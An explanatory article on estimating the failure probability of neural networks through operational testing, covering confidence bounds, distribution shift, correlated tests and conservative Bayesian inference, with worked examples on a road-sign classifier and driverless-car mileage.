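# Reliability assessment of deep learning models: statistical testing, failure groups and distribution shift

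## What it means for a neural network to be reliable

Assessing the reliability of a deep learning model means estimating how often it will give wrong outputs in use and stating how uncertain that estimate is. A deep learning model, or neural network, is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training procedure fits to example data. Developers usually test the model on inputs with known answers that they kept out of the training data, called a test set, and report the share of correct outputs. A model can score well on this test and still fail too often in use, because its failures may be concentrated on inputs that are rare in the test set, or because the inputs may change after testing.

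Most of the vocabulary comes from software reliability engineering, which has been applied for decades to telephone switches, spacecraft and nuclear protection systems. The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this definition to language models by replacing the period of time with a number of future tasks. The same replacement suits an image classifier, because it can make errors only when it classifies an image.

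### Demands, failures and the operational profile

A demand is one occasion on which the model must give an output. For a classifier, it is one image to label. For a language model, it is usually a whole task, which may run over several prompts. A failure is an output that is wrong by a stated criterion. Testers call whatever applies the criterion the oracle, which may be a person, a reference label or another program. Oracles make mistakes, and a sound classifier will look unreliable against wrong labels, so *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred. The choice of criterion also matters, because a language model that declines to answer a question has failed under some requirements and behaved correctly under others.

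The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the model meets in use. Together with the criterion of failure it fixes the failure probability p, the chance that the model fails on one input drawn from the profile. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, write it as a sum over all possible inputs x:

p = Σ Q(x) F(x)

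Here Q(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. So p is the total probability of the inputs on which the program fails. Older papers on protection systems call this quantity the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. For classifiers, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls it the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi. The paper replaces the sum with an integral because it treats the space of images as continuous.

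A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so the probability in its reliability reflects the assessor's uncertainty. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, trace this uncertainty to two things the assessor doesn't know: which inputs make the program fail, and which inputs will come next. Language models often add real randomness because they sample their words, so they may fail on a prompt today that they handled yesterday. The formula still holds if F(x) becomes the probability of failure on x, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

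A failure probability therefore belongs to a model and a profile together. Two people can run the same program and meet failures at very different rates because they use it for different things. Nobody can write down Q(x) for every possible image, and Frankl and colleagues concede that even a crude profile takes considerable effort. Assessors often work with a few types of input instead, each with its share of the demands and its own failure probability.

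All of this assumes that the network has the weights training produced and that the processor computes correctly. Hardware engineers use "reliability" to describe how well a network tolerates hardware faults. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a study of networks on small devices, emulates these faults by flipping random bits in a network's weights and intermediate values, and measures reliability by the resulting loss of accuracy. Here, p counts failures that happen without any hardware fault, such as misreading a snowy road sign.

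### Reliability over many demands

Reliability is the probability of no failure over a stated number of future demands under a stated operational profile. If the demands are independent and p is known, the probability of getting through n of them is

R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A network with a failure probability of 0.001 per demand has about a 90% chance of handling 100 demands without a failure, and about a 37% chance of handling 1,000.

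Independence here means that, once p is known, the result on one demand gives no information about the next. Whether this holds depends a good deal on what the assessor counts as a demand. A car's camera may take thirty pictures of the same sign in a second, all with the same dirt on the lens, and if the model misreads one of them it will probably misread the others. Strigini and Littlewood therefore treat a long stretch of related inputs as a single demand. Similarly, for language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count as one demand a task that starts in a new chat session with no memory of earlier ones. They exclude agents that carry memory from task to task, for which (1 − p)ⁿ is the wrong formula.

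The condition that p is known matters too. Suppose an assessor thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002. The probability of surviving 1,000 demands is then the average of 1 and 0.135, or about 57%. Putting the average p, 0.001, into the formula would give 37%. In practice p is never known exactly, so assessors work with confidence bounds, which are computed from test data by a method that gives a value at least as high as the true p in a stated share of repeated tests.

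### Accuracy, robustness and safety

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a fixed dataset. It is an estimate of 1 − p only if the developers drew that dataset at random from the operational profile, and often they did not. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that training data is normally balanced across classes so that the model learns all of them. A test set with the same balance can have very different class proportions from the inputs the model receives in use. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs from a common class and 20% of inputs from a rare one. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its error rate is 10.5%. If the rare class makes up 1% of inputs in use, the classifier's failure probability is about 1.2%. Here the test set overestimates the failure probability, but a test set with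 too few hard inputs would underestimate it.

Robustness means that small changes to an input, such as slight noise in the pixels, leave the model's output unchanged. An input that such a change pushes into a different class is an adversarial example, even when no attacker made it. According to *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), most robustness research concerns the worst case. The survey covers the alternative, which is to estimate how likely a failure is near a given input. A model can be robust in either sense without being reliable. Dong and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture, which is useless but perfectly robust because no perturbation can change its output. A model may also have adversarial examples close to many of its inputs and still have a low failure probability p, if those perturbations almost never occur in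 use. Robustness affects p only where the stable answer is also correct, and its effect is proportional to how often inputs from that neighbourhood occur in the operational profile.

Safety concerns only harmful failures. In a classifier of traffic lights, Dong and colleagues treat reading a red light as green as safety-critical, and other mistakes as matters of performance. If an assessor sets F(x) to 1 only for dangerous failures, the same sum gives the probability of a dangerous failure. A system that fails very rarely is still unsafe if those few failures are catastrophic, while a system can fail every day and be safe if it always stops in a harmless state. A single probability also doesn't show how severe the failures are, which matters for AI agents, language models that act through software tools. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most of their failures as benign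 and a few as catastrophic.

Research on AI agents also uses "reliability" in another sense, which is easy to confuse with the one above. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and deliberately keep these scores separate from the success rate. Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2s − 1)², averaged over tasks, where s is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent that fails a task on every run has s = 0 and scores the full 1, although its failure probability on that task is also 1. Such measures are useful to someone who must plan around an agent's behaviour, but they do not estimate p.

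### Two aims of testing

People test software either to find and remove faults, which is called debug testing, or to estimate how often it will fail, which is called operational testing. A debug tester picks inputs that look likely to cause trouble, such as extreme values, odd combinations and adversarial examples. An operational tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile and observes any failures. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres that go badly, and operational testing to the driving examination.

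Frankl and colleagues compare debug testing with operational testing in a simple model. A program fails on a single region of its inputs. An operational input falls in this region with probability q, and a debug test does so with probability d. If any test hits the region, the fault is repaired perfectly. The expected failure probability is q(1 − d)ᵀ after T debug tests and q(1 − q)ᵀ after T operational tests, so debug testing improves the program more whenever d exceeds q. With q = 0.001, d = 0.02 and 100 tests, the expected failure probability falls to about 0.00013 with debug testing and about 0.0009 with operational testing.

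That is an advantage, but the debug tester's failure rate of one in fifty reflects how the tester chose the inputs and has, in the paper's words, "no necessary relation" to the failure rate in use. A tester can still estimate that rate from deliberately difficult tests, but only by weighting each result to correct for how often such inputs occur in operation.

The number of faults found is no better as an estimate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. The standard evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao gives a simple example in which failure rates add up. Removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five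 years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Zhao and colleagues worry that the search for adversarial examples in neural networks may likewise use much of the testing budget on inputs that users will hardly ever encounter.

Faults are also hard to count. Frankl and colleagues argue that a fault can be defined only by the change that repairs it, so two competent teams may repair the same program differently and count different numbers of faults. They prefer to speak only of failures and the sets of inputs that produce them. This advice seems even more apt for neural networks, which have no faulty line of code to point to. The usual repair is further training, which changes many weights at once and can introduce new failures.

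### Kinds of distribution shift

Since p depends on the profile, it can change even when the model does not. A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the test data and the deployment data. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y) is the distribution of right answers, and P(y | x) is the distribution of right answers given the input. The literature distinguishes several kinds of shift by which of these distributions change.

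- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.
- Label shift: P(y) changes, while each class looks the same as before, so that P(x | y) stays fixed. A classifier of chest X-rays meets more pneumonia in winter, but pneumonia looks no different on the film.
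- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes and P(x) does not. If a government lowers the speed limit that a town-entry sign stands for, the same picture calls for a new answer.
- Subpopulation shift: known or hidden types of input change in frequency. A hospital that begins to admit more children sends its X-ray classifier more images of children.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write a subpopulation shift as two mixtures of the same groups, Σ α_g P_g before the shift and Σ β_g P_g after it, where P_g is the distribution of inputs and answers within group g. Only the weights differ. Subpopulation shift can therefore overlap with other kinds of shift. It is also a label shift if the groups are the classes, and a covariate shift if the groups are kinds of weather and the right answer for each image doesn't change.

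### A road-sign classifier

In an invented example, a car carries a neural network that classifies road signs. Each sign the car passes is one demand and reaches the network as a single image. A failure is any answer other than the sign's true class. The operational profile has three types of input: signs in daylight (95% of demands), signs in night rain (4.9%), and temporary signs partly covered by snow (0.1%). The overall failure probability is the average of the three types' failure probabilities, weighted by their shares of demands.

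| Type of input | Share of demands | Failure probability within the type | Share × failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in daylight | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 |
| Signs in night rain | 0.049 | 0.01 | 0.00049 |
| Temporary signs partly covered by snow | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.00040 |
| All signs | 1 | | 0.00184 |

The classifier's failure probability is therefore 0.00184, or about one failure in every 543 signs.

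## Bounding the failure probability with random tests

The road-sign classifier's failure probability, p, is 0.00184, but a tester doesn't know this. The tester can only draw signs at random from the operational profile, count how many the network misreads, and work out which values of p would make that result very unlikely. This gives useful bounds when the target is one failure in a thousand demands, but demonstrating the very low failure rates that aircraft and cars need would require more testing than anyone can carry out.

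### Tests without a failure

If n tests are independent and each fails with probability p, they all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester picks a small probability α, usually 0.05, and finds the p at which a failure-free run would have had only that chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α

The solution, p = 1 − α^(1/n), is the upper confidence bound at level 1 − α. If the true p were higher, the probability of a run without failures would be less than α.

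Solving for n instead gives the length of test that a target requires. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) / p

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the number of failure-free tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the target failure probability. The exact formula gives 2,995 tests for a bound of 0.001 and 29,956 for a bound of 0.0001. Lowering the bound tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about half as many again. Söhnlein and Saglietti, who apply the method to control software for automatic gearboxes, give 46,052 successful runs for a bound of 0.0001 at 99% confidence.

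On average, the road-sign classifier would misread five or six signs in 2,995 tests, so it has only about a 0.4% chance of passing them all.

### Tests with some failures

Few neural networks answer thousands of questions without a mistake, so testers usually need the general formula. If r of the n tests fail, the upper bound p_U is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) p_Uʲ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, summed over j = 0, 1, …, r

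Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing at most r failures if the failure probability were p_U. When r = 0, only one term remains, and the equation reduces to the failure-free one. Statisticians call p_U the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound. Most statistics packages compute it as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r. The textbook approximation, the observed failure rate plus a multiple of its standard error, is inaccurate when failures are rare and gives a bound of zero when there are none.

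The table gives the number of tests that brings the bound down to 0.001 at 95% confidence.

| Failures in the test | Tests needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 0.00021 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 0.00032 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 0.00039 |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 0.00048 |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 0.00059 |

If the road-sign classifier misreads 6 of 2,995 signs, the best estimate of p is 0.0020 and the 95% upper bound is 0.00395. Both are reasonable for a network whose true p is 0.00184, but the bound is about twice the estimate.

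The tester has to choose the number of tests before starting. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and continues to 4,740 to try to qualify under the second row. A model with p = 0.001 then has two opportunities to pass, and its overall probability of passing is about 7.6%, not 5%.

### What 95% confidence means

A confidence level describes the test procedure. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that, at 95% confidence, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the failure rate p were above the bound. This does not imply that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

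Suppose developers submit 1,000 models to the 2,995-test trial. Ten never fail, and the other 990 have a failure probability just above 0.001. All ten good models pass, and so do about 50 of the others. About five in six of the models that pass are therefore over the limit, even though the tester can report 95% confidence that each is within it. To calculate the probability that p is low, the tester must also specify how plausible the different values of p were before the test.

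A system with a low bound on p can still have a substantial chance of failing over many demands. Strigini and Littlewood consider a program that has passed 4,602 tests without a failure. If every value of p was equally plausible beforehand, this gives 99% confidence that p is below 0.001. On the same assumption, the program still has about an 18% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 demands. More generally, they report that a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

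### The limit on what testing can prove

IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control and protection systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each corresponding to a band of failure probabilities. The bands refer to dangerous failures per demand for functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and to dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use. The amounts of testing below come from the failure-free formula at 95% confidence and bring the bound only to the upper edge of each band.

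| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

Random tests can demonstrate even SIL 4 for a function that rarely has to act, provided that the tester can simulate its demands. For a function in continuous use, the tests would take 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing when developers validate software at SIL 4, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

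The road-sign classifier belongs with the continuous functions. If the car passes one sign a minute, a failure probability of 0.00184 means about 0.11 failures an hour. If every misreading were dangerous, this rate would be 11,000 times too high even for SIL 1. SIL 1 would require a failure probability below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per sign, and demonstrating this would require testing about 18 million signs without an error.

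*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, is the best-known statement of this problem. They consider a flight system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait would still be 114 years. Demonstrating this reliability at 95% confidence would take three times as long, with no failures during the test.

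Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process each one quickly. These need far less test time. If the flight system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the test time would fall to 1.3 years. An image classifier can likewise process stored pictures much faster than a car would encounter them. But someone has to collect those pictures and label them correctly, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Testing the road-sign classifier is therefore limited by the need for 18 million independent, labelled signs rather than by computing time.

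Repairing faults as they appear does not avoid the limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, follow a command and control system through testing and repair. After 6,380 seconds of execution, its estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds, so testing had taken 22 times as long as the mean time to failure it achieved. After 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds and the ratio had risen to 70. The faults that cause failures most often appear first, so developers are left looking for increasingly rare ones.

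These targets are still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the aviation requirement of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Testing alone can't show that a system meets this requirement, but it can rule out a system that is much worse than intended. Strigini and Littlewood recall a timing fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. The fault had a probability of more than 1 in 100 per mission, so a modest number of realistic tests would very probably have exposed it.

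### Road testing and driverless miles

The RAND Corporation applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. As Zhao and colleagues recount, RAND treated each mile as an independent test and used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles. Dividing ln(20) by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

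When RAND made this calculation, no fleet had driven nearly that far. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly RAND's distance, but Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes, so nobody can assume the miles were free of deaths. The company says it has driven too little for a statistically significant result on fatalities. It does publish rates for more common events, which take much less driving to estimate.

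| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a lower rate | Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | not published |

The first three human rates are Waymo's own benchmarks for the places where it drives, and the last is RAND's national figure. Waymo did have crashes of the first three kinds, so the third column only indicates how much evidence each comparison needs. There is strong evidence that Waymo's rates for those three are lower than the human average. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that drivers don't report, which favours its cars, but it finds the same 82% reduction for airbag crashes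 without such an adjustment. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

These numbers do not establish a fatality rate for automated driving, because human and automated driving may have different kinds of crash and therefore different ratios of deaths to injuries. The mileage also covers many software releases. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and it assesses each new release separately before deployment. The total therefore describes the service over several years, and a strict assessor would count only the miles driven by the current release as evidence for that release.

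### Dependent tests

The test counts so far are valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose the tester gathers 2,995 frames from about 100 drives, 30 frames per drive, each showing a different sign. Frames from the same drive share the weather and the light, so their failures tend to cluster. Strigini and Littlewood find similar clusters in conventional software, for instance when one failure corrupts stored data and causes the next. They warn that correlation between tests makes estimates of the failure probability optimistic.

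Survey statisticians measure the loss with a quantity called the design effect. Let m be the number of frames per drive and ρ the correlation between the results of two frames from the same drive. A single result has variance p(1 − p). The total number of failures in a drive has m of these variances plus m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p). Its variance is therefore

m p(1 − p) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

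If the frames were independent, the expression would be the same without the bracket. The bracket is the design effect, and dividing the number of frames by it gives the effective number of tests. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so 2,995 frames are equivalent to about 193 independent ones. If no frame fails, the bound is about 0.015, fifteen times weaker than the 0.001 that the tester might have reported. Taking more frames from the same drives hardly helps, since even with 90 frames per drive the effective number is below 200.

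For a run without failures this figure is only a guide. Such a run contains no information about ρ, so the tester has to take it from earlier tests or from a prior. The chance of seeing no failures also depends on how failures cluster, which the correlation alone does not determine. A safer method is to count each drive as one test, which fails if the network misreads any of its frames. A hundred independent drives without a failure give a bound of about 0.03 per drive. The failure probability per frame can't exceed that per drive, so the same bound holds for frames whatever the correlation.

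When some tests do fail, the tester can estimate the effect of clustering from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models, where several questions often concern the same passage of text. Let xᵢ be 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise, and let p̂ be the observed failure rate. The clustered standard error is the square root of

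(1/n²) Σ_g ( Σ_{i in g} (xᵢ − p̂) )²

where g runs over the clusters, here the drives. Adding up the deviations within a drive before squaring them gives more weight to failures that occur together. Suppose 6 of 3,000 frames from 100 drives fail, so that p̂ is 0.002. The ordinary standard error is 0.0008. If the six failures come from six different drives, the clustered standard error is also 0.0008, but if they all come from one drive it is 0.0020.

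Correlation has the opposite effect on predictions about use. If failures cluster in a few journeys, more journeys are free of failures than (1 − p)ⁿ predicts, even if p is correct. Strigini and Littlewood conclude that the prediction may err in either direction when both the tests and the demands in use are correlated. They suggest counting a long stretch of operation as one test, or sampling moments far apart.

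### Other conditions

Independence is one of several conditions behind the bound, and a breach of the others can matter just as much.

- The labels must be correct. An oracle that overlooks failures makes the bound too low. Strigini and Littlewood correct for this by replacing p in the formula with Op, where O is the share of failures that the oracle detects. If O is 0.8, then 2,995 tests without a detected failure support a bound of 0.00125, not 0.001. Labels that mark right answers as wrong make the bound too high. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail on 1% of its tests, which is ten times a target of 0.001.
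- The model must not change. Retraining may improve it or damage it, so results from the old version can mislead in either direction, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to the harm that a bad repair can do. Littlewood and Wright describe the usual practice for safety-critical software: a failure ends the test, the developers remove the fault, and the repaired program must then pass a new test without a failure.
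- The tests must come from the operational profile. The error can again go either way, and Strigini and Littlewood warn that a wrong profile could in theory produce any estimate between 0 and 1. Söhnlein and Saglietti add the condition that the failure probability should be roughly the same across all inputs. Tests drawn from the right profile do not need this, since each then fails with the average probability p, but it would make a wrong profile harmless.
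- The test set must be new to the developers. If they use it to choose between versions of a model, the chosen version will look better than it is. Suppose 20 versions each have a failure probability of 0.001 and fail on unrelated inputs. Each has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995 tests, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A tester can allow for 20 attempts by dividing α by 20, which raises the requirement to about 5,990 failure-free tests. This correction works only if the developers did not use the results of one attempt to design the next.

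## Combining test results with earlier evidence

A confidence bound uses only the test results. Assessors usually know something about the model before the test, such as how an earlier version behaved or whether a simpler system can catch its errors. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor first states how plausible each value of the failure probability p is, in a distribution called the prior. Updating the prior with the test results gives a posterior distribution, which supports statements such as "p has a 95% probability of being below 0.001". After a test with few or no failures, however, the posterior depends heavily on the prior.

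### Updating a full prior

The usual choice of prior is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(f − 1) (1 − p)^(s − 1)

for two positive numbers f and s. If r of n independent tests fail, the probability of that result is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Multiplying the two expressions gives another beta distribution, with f + r in place of f and s + n − r in place of s. The prior therefore acts like a record of f earlier failures and s earlier successes, and the posterior mean of p is

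(f + r) / (f + s + n)

Assessors who want to express ignorance often use the uniform prior, with f = s = 1, or the Jeffreys prior, with f = s = 0.5. If the road-sign classifier misreads 6 of 2,995 signs, the posterior means are 0.0023 and 0.0022, so the choice hardly matters. If it misreads none, the means are 0.00033 and 0.00017, which differ by a factor of two. Reaching a 95% probability that p is below 0.001 takes 2,994 failure-free tests with the uniform prior, but only about 1,920 with the Jeffreys prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) accepts such mathematically convenient priors when failures are plentiful, but calls any particular family of priors questionable when failures are rare or absent.

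The problem remains when real prior knowledge covers only part of the distribution. Suppose an assessor has good grounds for 90% confidence that p is at most 0.0001, has no opinion about the rest, and completes the prior by spreading the other 10% evenly between 0.0001 and 1. Two failure-free tests are then enough for 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001. This is because the even spread puts nearly all of that 10% on models that fail on a large share of their inputs, which one or two tests would probably expose. The even spread, for which the assessor had no evidence, therefore almost eliminates the need for testing.

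### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only the part of the prior that the assessor can justify. In the simplest case, this is a single statement that p is at most ε with probability θ. The value ε is typically the developers' target, and it lies below the bound b that the assessor wants to claim. Across the infinitely many priors that fit this statement, CBI finds the lowest posterior confidence that p is at most b.

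A model passes n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a failure-free run favours low values of p. The probability θ must lie somewhere between 0 and ε, and the run supports it least if all of it sits at ε. The remaining 1 − θ does most damage to the claim if it sits just above b, where a model breaks the bound but still has the best chance of passing. Any probability placed between ε and b would help the claim, so the worst prior has none there. Bayes' theorem then gives

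confidence in b = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This agrees with a theorem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) that holds for any number of failures. The worst prior in that theorem also has two points, which are ε and b when the test has no failures.

Suppose θ is 0.9, ε is 0.0001 and b is 0.001. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each failure-free test multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − b), or about 1.0009, so the assessor needs 830 failure-free tests. The failure-free bound, which uses no prior, required 2,995.

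| Prior confidence θ that p is at most 0.0001 | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.8 | 1,731 |
| 0.9 | 830 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

An assessor with θ below about 0.56 needs more tests than the failure-free bound requires. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. The failure-free bound requires 275 million miles to meet RAND's target of matching the human fatality rate. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. They also note that no amount of testing can support a bound below ε, because the assessor's statement allows all of the probability θ to lie exactly at ε.

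The worst prior depends on which quantity the assessor is calculating. For the highest possible posterior mean of p after 830 tests, the prior's second point moves from 0.001 to about 0.00135. Using that prior to calculate confidence in the bound would give 96.2% instead of 95%. The error is small here, but Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a prior in this way always gives an optimistic result.

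### Where the prior confidence could come from

An assessor has less evidence about a neural network than about conventional software, because nobody can trace the network's design back to a specification. Zhao and colleagues therefore take part of their evidence from outside the network. Many self-driving cars have a separate safety monitor with a simple job, such as stopping the car, and engineers may be able to verify the monitor by conventional methods. The assessor could then estimate what share of similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of safety faults after long use, and reduce that share somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. This supports a value of θ for the car as a whole, but not for the network alone.

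*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives a prior bound for the network itself from formal verification of its robustness. A robust network can still be unreliable, so getting from robustness to p needs a separate argument. The framework leaves the contribution of other development activities an open problem. Assessors can also question experts under a formal protocol, but Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such judgements need not yield one correct value. They recommend repeating the calculation for every defensible value. In the table above, lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.8 more than doubles the amount of testing required.

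Evidence can also come from an earlier version of the model. Under the IEC 61508 standard, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict when there is reason to think the new version is better, for instance because engineers removed known defects or added a safety monitor. In their method, an assessor states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one.

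Even a little doubt about the improvement adds a lot of testing. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the old version of a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If φ is 1, the new version needs no testing. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million miles, and if φ is 0.8, about 170 million. This last figure is more than the old version needed because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its target and has no such direct belief about the new one. Retraining can also make a model worse, so the assessor would need evidence for a high φ.

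The main objection to this approach is that the shorter trial is justified only if the assessor's prior belief is sound. The road-sign classifier has a p of 0.00184, so an assessor who is 90% confident that its p is at most 0.0001 is badly mistaken. The classifier has a 22% chance of passing the 830-test trial, compared with 0.4% for the 2,995-test trial. Or suppose that developers submit 1,000 models, half with a p of 0.0001 and half with a p just above 0.001. About 460 of the first group pass the shorter trial, but so do about 218 of the second. Only 68% of the models that pass are within the 0.001 bound, although the assessor reports 95% confidence for each. CBI spares the assessor from inventing the rest of the prior, but it does not correct a θ that is too high.

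### What one failure does

If one of n tests fails, the probability of the result is proportional to p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is zero when p is zero. The assessor's statement that p is at most ε is consistent with all of the probability θ being at p = 0, which the failure rules out. Worst-case confidence in b therefore drops to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it.

The remedy is to add a second statement, that p is certainly no lower than some positive limit l. For a small l, the worst prior now puts θ at l, and the number of tests needed for a confidence c, including the one that failed, is

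n = 1 + [ln(b/l) + ln(c(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − c)))] / ln((1 − l) / (1 − b))

With the same θ, ε and b as before, this gives the following numbers for 95% confidence.

| Lower limit l on p | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | no number is enough |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | about 28,400 |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 12,300 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 7,660 |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 5,400 |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit l adds about 2,300 tests. All these test totals exceed the 4,740 that the ordinary confidence bound requires with one failure. If l is 10⁻⁶ and the first 830 tests succeed but the next one fails, confidence falls from 95% to about 2%.

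The lower limit l, the lowest failure rate the model is assumed to be capable of, needs evidence. Raising it rules out better models, but it also lets confidence recover sooner, so an assessor who sets it high for convenience is making an optimistic assumption. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile for cars, because tyres and engines sometimes fail whatever the software does, but this reasoning does not cover the network's own errors. For classifiers, Salako and Muhammad suggest looking at the best comparable models. They cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. They also mention estimates of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on given data. An assessor who can't exclude smaller values should lower the limit, to zero if necessary, and accept the result.

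### The chance of surviving future demands

An operator may care less about p than about the chance of getting through the next m demands without a failure. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) find the lowest value of this chance that is consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. The assessor divides the range of p into intervals and assigns a probability to each. Infinitely many priors fit these probabilities, each defining a separate inference problem, and the conservative answer is the lowest result among them. Salako and Muhammad prove that the worst prior places all of each interval's probability at a single point, usually an endpoint, which reduces the search to solving a small set of equations.

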